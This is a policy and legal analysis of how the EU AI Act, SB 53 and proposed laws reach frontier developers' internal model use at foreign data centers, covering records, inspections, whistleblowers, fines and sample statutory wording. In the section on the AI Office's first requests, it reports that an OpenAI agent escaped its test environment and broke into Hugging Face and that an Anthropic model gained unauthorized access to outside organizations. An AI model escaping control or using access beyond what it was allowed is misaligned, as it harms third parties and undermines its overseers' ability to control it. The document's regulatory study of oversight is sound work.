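The European Commission thinks the EU AI Act covers a developer's internal use of a model outside the Union when a version of that model is on sale in the Union. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and includes everything the developer then does to the model, before or after release. An internal version with fewer restrictions and the version on sale are therefore one model. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk continuously throughout this lifecycle, wherever the computers are located.

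A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts. A developer preparing a model for Europe might therefore have to send this notice before it starts training the model in Malaysia.

The Commission's position is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes development before a model reaches the market. The Act also defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, so a developer could argue that it was not a provider until release day. On that view, it would have no obligations before then, though on release it would need to have assessed risks from the model's whole history. Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers risks from a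 model's development as well as its use, and a developer can reduce development risks only while development is under way.

If the developer releases the model, the two views may have similar practical effects, since it would be foolish to reach release day without a risk assessment. The effects differ greatly if the developer cancels the release. The AI Office would then have to argue that the company had a provider's duties for a model it never released. A developer could also say that it had not yet decided whether to release the model in Europe, and only its internal documents would show whether that was true.

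The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds more specific commitments. Several companies have signed it, according to Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). Signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to continue developing or using the model only if they find those risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of systemic risk.

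Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model. It must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how the company plans to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The report on a released model could therefore reveal that the company used it for months of research in Malaysia, or is using a more capable unreleased model to improve it. These commitments have limited legal force. According to the Omnibus, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, although companies can rely on an approved code to show how they meet their duties.

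A developer could try to separate internal use from market release by keeping a large model permanently internal and releasing only a smaller one distilled from it. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It treats any further development by the same provider after the original pre-training run as part of the same model. The AI Office could argue that this includes the smaller model, which would make the large model's months of internal use part of the same lifecycle. If the smaller model had its own large pre-training run, the developer would have a good argument that the two models were separate and that the large one had never reached the market.

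### The four cases under the Act

The table assumes a Californian developer whose models exceed the 10^25 threshold.

| Case | Rules for AI systems | Systemic-risk duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use | Apply only if people in the Union use the output | Probably do not apply, unless the model is essential to a European product |
| Foreign affiliate | Apply only if people in the Union use the results | Do not apply unless the group markets the model in the Union or uses it there |
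| Shared output | Apply | Likely apply if Dublin staff can use the agent; probably not if they only receive its output |
| Later release | Apply from release, or earlier if people in the Union use the output | Apply from release; the Commission would start at pre-training |

The remote-use case by itself has no connection to the Union. Having customers in the Union does not create one under the text of Article 2, but it may under the Commission's guidelines if the company needs the internal model to serve those customers. This is the most important practical difference between the strict reading of Article 2 and the Commission's reading.

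When a foreign affiliate develops the model, the Act is clearer than SB 53 about which company is responsible. If a parent has a subsidiary develop a model and then markets it in the Union under its own name, the parent is the provider. If the subsidiary supplies the model to its parent outside the Union, and the parent puts a system containing it into service in the Union, the Commission would normally treat the subsidiary as the provider. The subsidiary can avoid this by clearly ruling out use of its model on the Union market, but the parent then becomes the provider, so the group cannot use its corporate structure to leave the model without one. If the subsidiary sends only research results to California, the model has not reached the Union and has no provider under the Act.

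In the shared-output case, the developer's obligations depend on whether the Dublin staff can log in to the agent. If even one of them can, the developer has arguably put the system into service in the Union and placed the model on the market, unless the exception for internal processes applies. If they receive only reports, the developer probably has only the light duties that apply to systems. A developer could keep its strongest internal model out of Article 55 by giving its European offices no logins and having colleagues in California run the agent for them. This would slow the Dublin researchers down, but it would cost far less than moving a data center.

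## Getting records, inspections and penalties across borders

A regulator whose law covers a model in Malaysia still has to find out what the model is doing there. It can give orders to a company in its own country, but the results depend on what that company can get from the Malaysian site and what the company would lose by refusing.

### Documents stored abroad

Courts direct their orders to people and companies rather than places. Under the federal rules for civil lawsuits, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are stored in San Francisco or on a server in Malaysia. California's rules use the same phrase, and the state's attorney general can also issue investigative subpoenas before suing. In the remote-use case, the developer plainly controls the logs because its engineers can open them from their desks.

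A subsidiary's files are harder to classify because federal courts disagree about what "control" means. Courts in New York ask whether a company has the practical ability to get the documents, while the Ninth Circuit requires a legal right to obtain them on demand. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), buyers who alleged price fixing subpoenaed the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand for records about a trade association. A Swiss firm in the same international network had the records, but the two firms were separate businesses. The court refused to order the American firm to produce the records because it had no legal right to obtain them.

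A parent that owns all of a subsidiary will usually pass either test, because it can replace the directors and demand the files. If a local investor owns half, the answer may depend on the shareholders' agreement. A developer that rents a site may not control the operator's records of which chips ran and for how long unless its contract gives it a right to them.

The host country may also forbid disclosure. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), people injured in an Iowa plane crash sued the plane's makers, two companies owned by the French state. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts ask foreign authorities for help obtaining evidence, and that French law made it a crime to provide the evidence any other way. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that the French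 law did not take away an American court's power to order the companies to produce the evidence.

A judge must still take the foreign law into account. The Court's factors include how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and which country's interests would suffer more. Most of these would favor a request for the logs of one incident in which an agent in Malaysia got around its controls, but not a demand for records of everything a subsidiary had ever run.

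Courts can impose heavy fines on companies that cite foreign secrecy laws to withhold information. In *Richmark v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld contempt fines of $10,000 a day against a Beijing company that refused to disclose its assets, citing Chinese state secrecy law. Courts are more lenient with a company that has tried in good faith to get permission. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a trial judge could not dismiss a Swiss company's lawsuit over bank records that Swiss authorities had blocked it from producing, but could draw unfavorable conclusions from their absence. A developer that could not legally produce its Malaysian logs could therefore still lose a case because they were missing.

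### The CLOUD Act and a developer's own logs

In December 2013, US investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails from its data center in Dublin. In 2016, the federal appeals court in New York held that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not authorize warrants for data stored abroad.

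The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Court ruled, and the Court dismissed the case as moot. The act requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce customer data that they possess or control, wherever they store it. It also allows agreements with other countries that let investigators in each country send orders directly to companies in the other in serious criminal cases. The United States has such agreements with Britain and Australia.

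The US CLOUD Act has little effect on a developer's logs of its own agents, because these are not customer data. The government can demand them with an ordinary subpoena, which could already be used to obtain documents held abroad before the act passed in 2018.

The CLOUD Act matters more if the developer rents computers from an American cloud company, such as Oracle. Investigators could then demand the developer's files from that company without asking the developer. But they usually need a warrant to get the contents of those files, and a warrant requires evidence of a crime, while failing to send a summary under SB 53 leads only to a civil penalty. Justice Department guidance from 2017 also tells prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself where practical. The act would be most useful in a hacking investigation in which prosecutors feared that the developer might delete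 its logs. Even then, the cloud company might have only encrypted files that it could not read.

Richardson and colleagues point out that China also has laws that make its companies hand over data stored abroad. A developer that rented from a Chinese operator in Malaysia could therefore expose its logs to the Chinese government as well.

### Inspecting a foreign site

International law bars officials from exercising their powers in another country without its consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927, and some countries also enforce it through criminal law. In Switzerland, a person who performs an official act for a foreign state without permission can go to prison for up to three years. A Californian inspector could therefore break the host country's law even if the developer had agreed to the inspection.

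State regulators have little power to inspect developers even at home, so a national border limits them less than it might seem. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site.

Host countries sometimes let foreign inspectors in. The U.S. Commerce Department sends officials abroad to check that controlled goods, including chips, are where the buyer said they would be, which requires the host government's cooperation. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, the department begins to place the buyer on a list that makes further purchases harder. After another 60 days, it can impose stricter restrictions. A data center that needs more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to want the visit, but the officials check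 the chips, not the behavior of the models running on them.

American accounting inspectors gained access to China in a similar way. For more than a decade, China had blocked them from inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing audit files. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors. The UAE's interest in American chips could give Washington similar leverage over inspections in Abu Dhabi, but California has no comparable leverage.

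Under a more unusual arrangement, called a "data embassy," Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases in a data center in Luxembourg. A 2017 agreement between the two countries bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the Estonian premises without permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies operate data centers there under another country's law.

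Such an arrangement could help or hinder an AI regulator. If it put a developer's site under American law and admitted American officials, they could inspect the site almost as easily as one in Texas. If it only kept out the host country's officials, it would exclude the inspectors best placed to enter and provide no replacements.

### Whether employees abroad can safely report

A subpoena is most useful when an employee has told the regulator what to ask for. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting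 channel.

These protections aren't limited to events in California, so they cover a safety researcher in San Francisco who reports what an agent did in Malaysia. This is a major advantage for the regulator in the remote-use case. An engineer with no safety responsibilities would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. Kwon and Casper list the RAISE Act as having no whistleblower protections of its own.

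Staff who work abroad are in a much weaker position. Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at the Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens, told his superiors that colleagues were making corrupt payments to officials in China and North Korea. He alleged that Siemens restricted his authority and dismissed him in response. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, an American financial law that protects whistleblowers, because Siemens had shares listed in New York. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against him because it found no clear sign that Congress had meant the protection to apply abroad, and held that the listing was not enough to make the dispute domestic.

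Siemens is a German company, but employees abroad may be unprotected even if the parent company is American. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), an Argentine employee of the Massachusetts company's Latin American subsidiaries said he was fired for reporting false accounts. Another federal appeals court held that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an earlier financial law, did not cover him either. SB 53 does not mention employees abroad, so a Malaysian subsidiary's staff would face the same objection under California's presumption against extraterritoriality.

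The host country's law may not protect whistleblowers either. Malaysia's whistleblower act protects reports to Malaysian enforcement agencies, so an engineer there who wrote to California's attorney general would probably have no protection under it. Regulators can still reward whistleblowers they cannot protect. A month after the *Liu* decision, the Securities and Exchange Commission awarded more than $30 million to a whistleblower living abroad, but SB 53 offers no such reward.

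Irish law protects workers in Dublin who report wrongdoing, even if it happened outside Ireland, and EU whistleblower rules apply to breaches of the AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool. A worker in Malaysia might be able to send it a tip, but Irish employment law would not ordinarily protect that person's job.

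### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand much of what an inspector would look for without leaving Brussels. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets it require a provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risk, *Article 92* of the same edition lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

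*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

None of this depends on where the servers are. If engineers in California can log in to a cluster in Malaysia, the developer can give an evaluator in Brussels a login too. But these provisions do not let officials enter a building. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does let the Commission inspect a company's premises. An evaluator who works remotely sees only the systems the developer connects, and might not learn that a second cluster exists.

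American export controls could also hinder European requests. If the Commerce Department sent a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, the developer might need an American license to comply.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to reduce risk when an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. For a model that was never for sale, a measure to reduce risk would matter more than a restriction, withdrawal or recall. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

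A foreign company cannot easily avoid these requests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rule that a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the EU market. The AI Office may contact the representative instead of the provider. *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* states that a representative with reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. A developer that keeps all its models off the EU market doesn't need a representative.

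These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, so a developer could refuse to answer questions about an internal model by arguing that the Act does not cover it. Refusing would be risky for a company that sells other models in Europe. The Commission could say it needs the information to assess those models, for example because the internal model helped to train them. It can fine a provider for an incomplete answer.

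### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

The Commission then turned to incidents during internal testing. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the matter raised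 doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organization based in the EU, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. An affected European organization would give the Commission a territorial link to the harm. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has already obtained information about internal testing at two American companies through these requests, even though lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to that testing.

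The AI Office may find it harder to check companies' answers than to get them. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also points to a shortage of independent evaluators qualified to test frontier models. Distance makes checking harder, because staff who cannot visit a site need more expertise to notice what a company has left out.

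### Collecting a fine

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider for breaking the rules or for withholding information or access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $40 billion could owe up to $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

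The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Its investigative steps restart this period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Commission could therefore still fine a developer for a breach during internal use of a model in 2027, even if it learned of the breach only after the model's release in 2028.

A fine is harder to collect from a company with no presence in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service for the police. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed about €95 million in fines and penalties on it. After the Dutch decision, Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. It largely ignored the other EU authorities too.

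European regulators could do little to collect their fines from Clearview, because American courts ordinarily do not enforce other countries' fines and the company had no known European assets to seize. The Dutch data protection authority began to examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Criminal charges could matter to managers who wanted to travel to Europe, even if the company never did business there.

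Frontier developers have much more to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have subsidiaries in Ireland and many paying customers across Europe. National courts in the EU can enforce a Commission fine against bank accounts, shares in a subsidiary and money that European customers owe. The threat to take a developer's models off the market may be stronger still, since the lost sales could soon exceed the fine. *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, argues that only a handful of governments can effectively enforce their rules abroad. The EU is among the most likely to succeed against AI developers, because they want its customers.

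The developer's home government may retaliate. After the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner closely associated with that law, from entering the country. Such pressure could make the Commission more cautious about bringing a case based on testing in the United States.

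If the provider is a foreign subsidiary, the maximum fine is open to dispute. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its corporate group. A Malaysian research subsidiary that counted as the provider but had no revenue could argue that its maximum was €15 million. The Commission would probably reply that the whole group is one undertaking, as it does in competition cases.

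The border does little to stop California or New York from collecting a penalty from an American parent, because the parent's assets are in the United States. Collecting is much harder if only the Malaysian subsidiary owes the duty. A California court would need jurisdiction over the subsidiary, and ownership by a California company is not enough by itself. Even if the state won, it probably couldn't enforce the penalty in Malaysia, because Malaysian courts, like American ones, generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

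The table assumes that a relevant duty applies and that the developer is based in California.

| Case | Evidence obtainable | Sanction available |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use | Logs that staff in California can open, and reports from protected employees there | State penalties, collected from the company at home |
| Foreign affiliate | The parent's records, and the subsidiary's files if the parent has a right to them | State penalties if the parent owed the duty; little against the subsidiary alone |
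| Shared output | Instructions and outputs held in New York and Dublin, and reports from staff there | New York penalties from 2027; EU fines if the developer is the model's provider |
| Later release | Documents and model access that the Commission requests, including records of earlier internal use | State penalties, EU fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, and withdrawal from the EU market |

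## Writing rules that do not depend on where the computers are

Legislatures could close many of the gaps in these laws by changing a few words. As the laws are written, a developer can avoid a duty by changing something that has little to do with danger, such as which of its offices can log in to the model.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an Institute for Law & AI article, describes how rules on new technology fail when lawmakers rely on a poor substitute for what they care about. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so the treaty did not count them as in orbit. The two countries agreed on a better ban in 1979. Location is a similar substitute. It suited factories, whose managers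 and machines were usually in one country, but a company can copy software abroad in minutes.

### Regulate the company

A law could instead be based on the developer's size rather than on a particular model or site. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company's duties could then cover all its frontier AI work, including internal use, security and staff vetting.

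Their reasons have little to do with location. They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, probably took well under 10^26 operations to train but could outperform many larger models at coding. Compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include the operations that produced artificial training data or those wasted on a run that failed and restarted. Some dangers, such as a stolen research secret or dozens of small models working together, don't come from a single model.

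A company-based rule also solves several problems with location. A regulator would not need to show that a model in Malaysia had passed a threshold, and a small model distilled from a large one would no longer fall outside the law. The company would already have duties when training began, so its home regulator could act before a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of such a duty, without endorsing it. The company would disclose, at regular intervals, major new capabilities in any model it is training, storing or using.

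Their main precedent is finance. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, but they supervise each bank as a whole company because its products and risks change constantly. No regulator oversaw the whole of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which ran its business from London through companies registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. This helped it hide enormous losses until regulators closed it in 1991. The following year, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centers, agreed that one home authority should supervise each international bank's worldwide business.

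A developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat such companies as one, using tests for common control in banking and for integrated enterprises in labor law. They add that evasion would be easy to notice because only five to ten American companies develop frontier AI. This is a good reply, but applying those tests can take years of litigation, so it would be simpler to count the whole corporate group's spending from the start.

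Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that the rule would not cover smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread. They accept that other rules might then be needed, but think the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks.

A company-based law would still need to specify that it applied to work abroad, because covering a company does not settle how far its duties extend. California's labor laws plainly covered Oracle in the overtime case, yet Oracle won on the claims about work its instructors had done in other states.

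### Make the parent answer for its affiliates

Congress already made parent companies responsible for records kept by foreign subsidiaries in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The act's accounting rules require companies with shares listed in the United States to keep accurate records and maintain financial controls, and these duties extend to subsidiaries they control. A parent can be liable for a subsidiary's false records even if nobody at headquarters knew about them. By contrast, the act's better-known ban on bribery ordinarily does not bind a foreign subsidiary acting alone outside the United States.

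In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that employees of Oracle's Indian subsidiary had arranged for distributors to hold about $2.2 million outside the company's books. Oracle paid a $2 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. The commission brought the case against the American parent for poor records and controls, so it did not need jurisdiction over anyone in India.

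The parent has a lighter duty if it holds half or less of the other company's votes. It then only has to use its influence in good faith, as far as is reasonable, to get that company to adopt proper accounting controls. What is reasonable depends partly on the size of the parent's stake and on the host country's law and business practices.

An AI law could require a parent company to find out what its subsidiaries do with their models. Congress went further on job discrimination in 1991, when it treated discrimination by a foreign company as the act of the American employer that controls it.

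A parent company might reply that it cannot report what the host country's law keeps secret. The good-faith rule protects a company in that position, but it could also encourage developers to choose hosts with strict secrecy laws. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by accepting secrecy as an excuse only if the company had told the regulator about the restriction before work began there.

### A sample clause

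A federal clause combining a company-based trigger with responsibility for affiliates might read:

> (a) This section applies to any company that is incorporated or has its headquarters in the United States if it and its affiliates together spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year. (b) Every three months, the company shall assess the catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI models that it or any affiliate trained or used internally, directly or through a contractor, inside or outside the United States, and shall report its findings to the Secretary of Commerce. (c) If others hold half or more of the votes in an affiliate, the company shall try in good faith to obtain the information it needs, and shall report what it could not obtain. (d) "Affiliate" means any company that controls, is controlled by or is under common control with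 the company, directly or indirectly, and any company in which it holds at least a quarter of the votes.

The clause would change the foreign-affiliate case as follows.

| Phrase | What it changes |
|---|---|
| "incorporated or has its headquarters in the United States" | The parent owes the duty, so a court needs no jurisdiction over the subsidiary |
| "it and its affiliates together spent" | Moving the research budget to Malaysia does not take the parent below the threshold |
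| "it or any affiliate trained or used" | Nobody has to prove which company "initiated the training", as under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
| "directly or through a contractor" | Hiring an independent Malaysian laboratory to run the model does not end the duty |
| "inside or outside the United States" | The text clearly covers work abroad, which overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality |
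| "shall report its findings to the Secretary" | Any failure to report happens at the parent's offices |
| "try in good faith" | A parent with a local partner that refuses to share records must disclose the gap, but is not liable for it |
| "directly or indirectly" | The clause avoids the FRONTIER Act's apparent omission of directly owned subsidiaries |

California could adopt the same clause for companies based there. Its express wording would rebut the presumption that defeated the Oracle instructors' claims, and the Barclays tax case supports requiring a company to collect information from its foreign affiliates. The First Amendment would still be a problem because the clause compels companies to assess uncertain risks.

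Under the clause, the government would learn about a subsidiary's work, but it would need a separate power to restrict anything dangerous.

### Set conditions for selling a model

A government can also ban the sale of a model unless its developer managed the risks properly beforehand, wherever the work took place. The pork case gives American states some support for this, because California could set conditions on how farmers elsewhere raised pigs whose meat was sold in the state.

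Drug regulation is a closer precedent for conduct before release. A company can run a drug trial in Malaysia without permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But if it relies on that trial to sell the drug in the United States, it must show that the researchers met recognized standards for ethics and data. The FDA must also be able to verify the data, by inspecting the site if necessary.

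An equivalent AI rule could require a developer to show at release that it had assessed the model's risks every three months since training began. The rule could extend to any internal model that wrote the new model's training data or scored its attempts during reinforcement learning, since those models were used to make the product. It would then cover both the case where a model is released later and some of the work done by foreign affiliates.

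The main weakness is that a developer can keep its best models internal, and making release harder could encourage this. A government could respond by requiring a developer that sells any model there to report on all its models. The EU could probably do this without losing developers, because they want its customers. A small country that tried it might lose access to the models. An American state would face a further difficulty, because it would be regulating models that nobody there could buy.

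### Attach conditions to chips

The United States already uses nuclear exports to control what buyers later do with the technology. American companies generally cannot export reactors or nuclear fuel unless the buyer's government has signed an agreement that accepts international inspections and gives the United States a say over what happens to the fuel. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE also gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

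A chip license could require the data center's operator to record who runs large workloads, admit independent evaluators and impose safety duties on its tenants. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have attached security and location conditions to large data centers abroad. License conditions have an advantage over corporate law because they bind the operator no matter who owns the model, so they could cover a foreign laboratory with no American parent.

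But a developer can rent chips that are already installed. Congress could partly address this by making an operator's future chip purchases depend on how it runs its existing chips, since operators regularly need newer ones. Congress should also expressly add the risk of losing control of AI to the purposes of the 2018 export control act. Otherwise, a court might decide that safety conditions go beyond the act.

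*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three chip bills that Amodei supports. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location data would help a regulator find a data center but would not identify the models running there. Stricter conditions could push some buyers toward Chinese chips.

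### Agree on rules with host countries

The government of the country where a data center is located can enter it, so that government's cooperation would solve problems that better-written domestic laws cannot. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy, partly by how easily companies could move to escape national rules. It finds strong benefits from international cooperation in overseeing computing providers, evaluating models and monitoring incidents, but lower or mixed benefits for policy on distributing chips.

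On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four proposed guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

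Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which could happen entirely inside a company. But the four guardrails do not mention internal use or specify which country would check a foreign site. Malaysia, the UAE and Norway are not in the G20, so the compact would have to be open to other countries to cover much of the work discussed here.

Tax law offers a model for the missing details. In 2010, Congress required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans and imposed a 30 percent tax on certain payments to banks that refused. Many banks would have broken their own countries' privacy laws by complying. The United States then made agreements with more than 100 countries. Most of these agreements let banks report to their own government, which passes the information to the United States. Malaysia could likewise collect reports from data centers and share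 them with American regulators, so that developers would not have to break Malaysian law to comply with American law.

Such agreements take years to negotiate, and countries competing for data centers may not want to burden those facilities. The United States can offer access to chips in return, as it did with nuclear fuel. That could work with the few countries able to host a large training run, but developers could move internal inference to many others. An American agreement should also expressly preserve state reporting laws. Otherwise, a developer might argue that the agreement overrode those laws, as insurers did in the Holocaust insurance case.

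The table shows how each design would treat a Californian developer.

| Design | Remote use | Foreign affiliate | Shared output | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-based law | Covered | Uncertain unless the law mentions affiliates | Covered at home; New York and the EU still need a link | Covered from the start of training |
| Parent's responsibility | Already covered | Covered | Adds staff whom subsidiaries employ | Adds models that subsidiaries train |
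| Conditions on sales | Covered if the model helps make a product on sale | Same | Same | Covered, but perhaps checked only at release |
| Conditions on chips | Covered if the site needs a license | Same | Same | Covered while the conditions last |
| Host-country agreement | Covered if the host joins | Same | Same | Covered before and after release |

### What Amodei's proposals would need

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a pause but proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

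*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes proposals by Amodei that directly cover internal use. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either activity if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by never releasing a model, but it might still try to do so by moving the work to a foreign subsidiary.

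**Evaluators.** Amodei wants independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees. Parekh explains that this idea is modeled on bank supervision. But an employee in San Francisco may not have a login for a subsidiary's cluster in Malaysia, or even know the cluster exists. The law would need to guarantee evaluators the same access as staff at the developer and every affiliate, including at rented sites. The developer would then have to include this right of access in its contracts with data center operators. Evaluators from a private organization could often work remotely or visit as the company's guests, although a host country might treat them as foreign officials if they used government powers.

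Under Amodei's proposal, a much stronger new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this waiting period. The wording does not specify who must wait or where. As with the federal bills, this omission would probably not matter for engineers in California, but a court might well decide that the ban did not apply to a subsidiary's engineers in Kuala Lumpur.

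Anthropic is already trying a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and could extend the delay over time. Häggström (2026), who considers 14 days far too short, quotes Anthropic's promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*: "we will not apply that model" to research on making future models more capable. Because the promise is about what "we" will do, it covers the company wherever its computers are. A statute would need to cover the company just as clearly and its affiliates more clearly.

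A suitable rule might prohibit a covered company from using a new frontier model, or its outputs, anywhere in the world to improve another model's capabilities until the wait was over. It would also prohibit the company from letting an affiliate or contractor do so. Covering outputs matters because a subsidiary could otherwise use the model to write training data and send the data to California.

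Careful wording matters more in a law that imposes a waiting period than in a reporting law because companies would gain more by evading it. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, the median of a wide range of outcomes. Parekh relays Amodei's observation that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that avoided the wait could gain an important lead, and renting a few thousand chips abroad would be cheap by comparison.

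Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. California could then try to add foreign affiliates if Congress omitted them. The FRONTIER Act would make that much harder because it limits new state obligations.

### The case against reaching abroad

The United States has tried to control foreign subsidiaries before, and its allies resisted. In June 1982, President Reagan extended a ban on selling equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline so that it also covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and Britain directed companies there to honor their contracts. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned subsidiary to deliver its equipment, finding that international law did not justify applying the ban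 to it. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

A waiting period that applied to a Malaysian subsidiary could cause a similar dispute, especially if Malaysia wanted the research. Requiring the parent to report would be less provocative because it would not prohibit the subsidiary from doing anything. The FCPA's accounting rules have worked this way for decades. If lawmakers want to restrict the work itself, they could start with what the parent supplies to the subsidiary.

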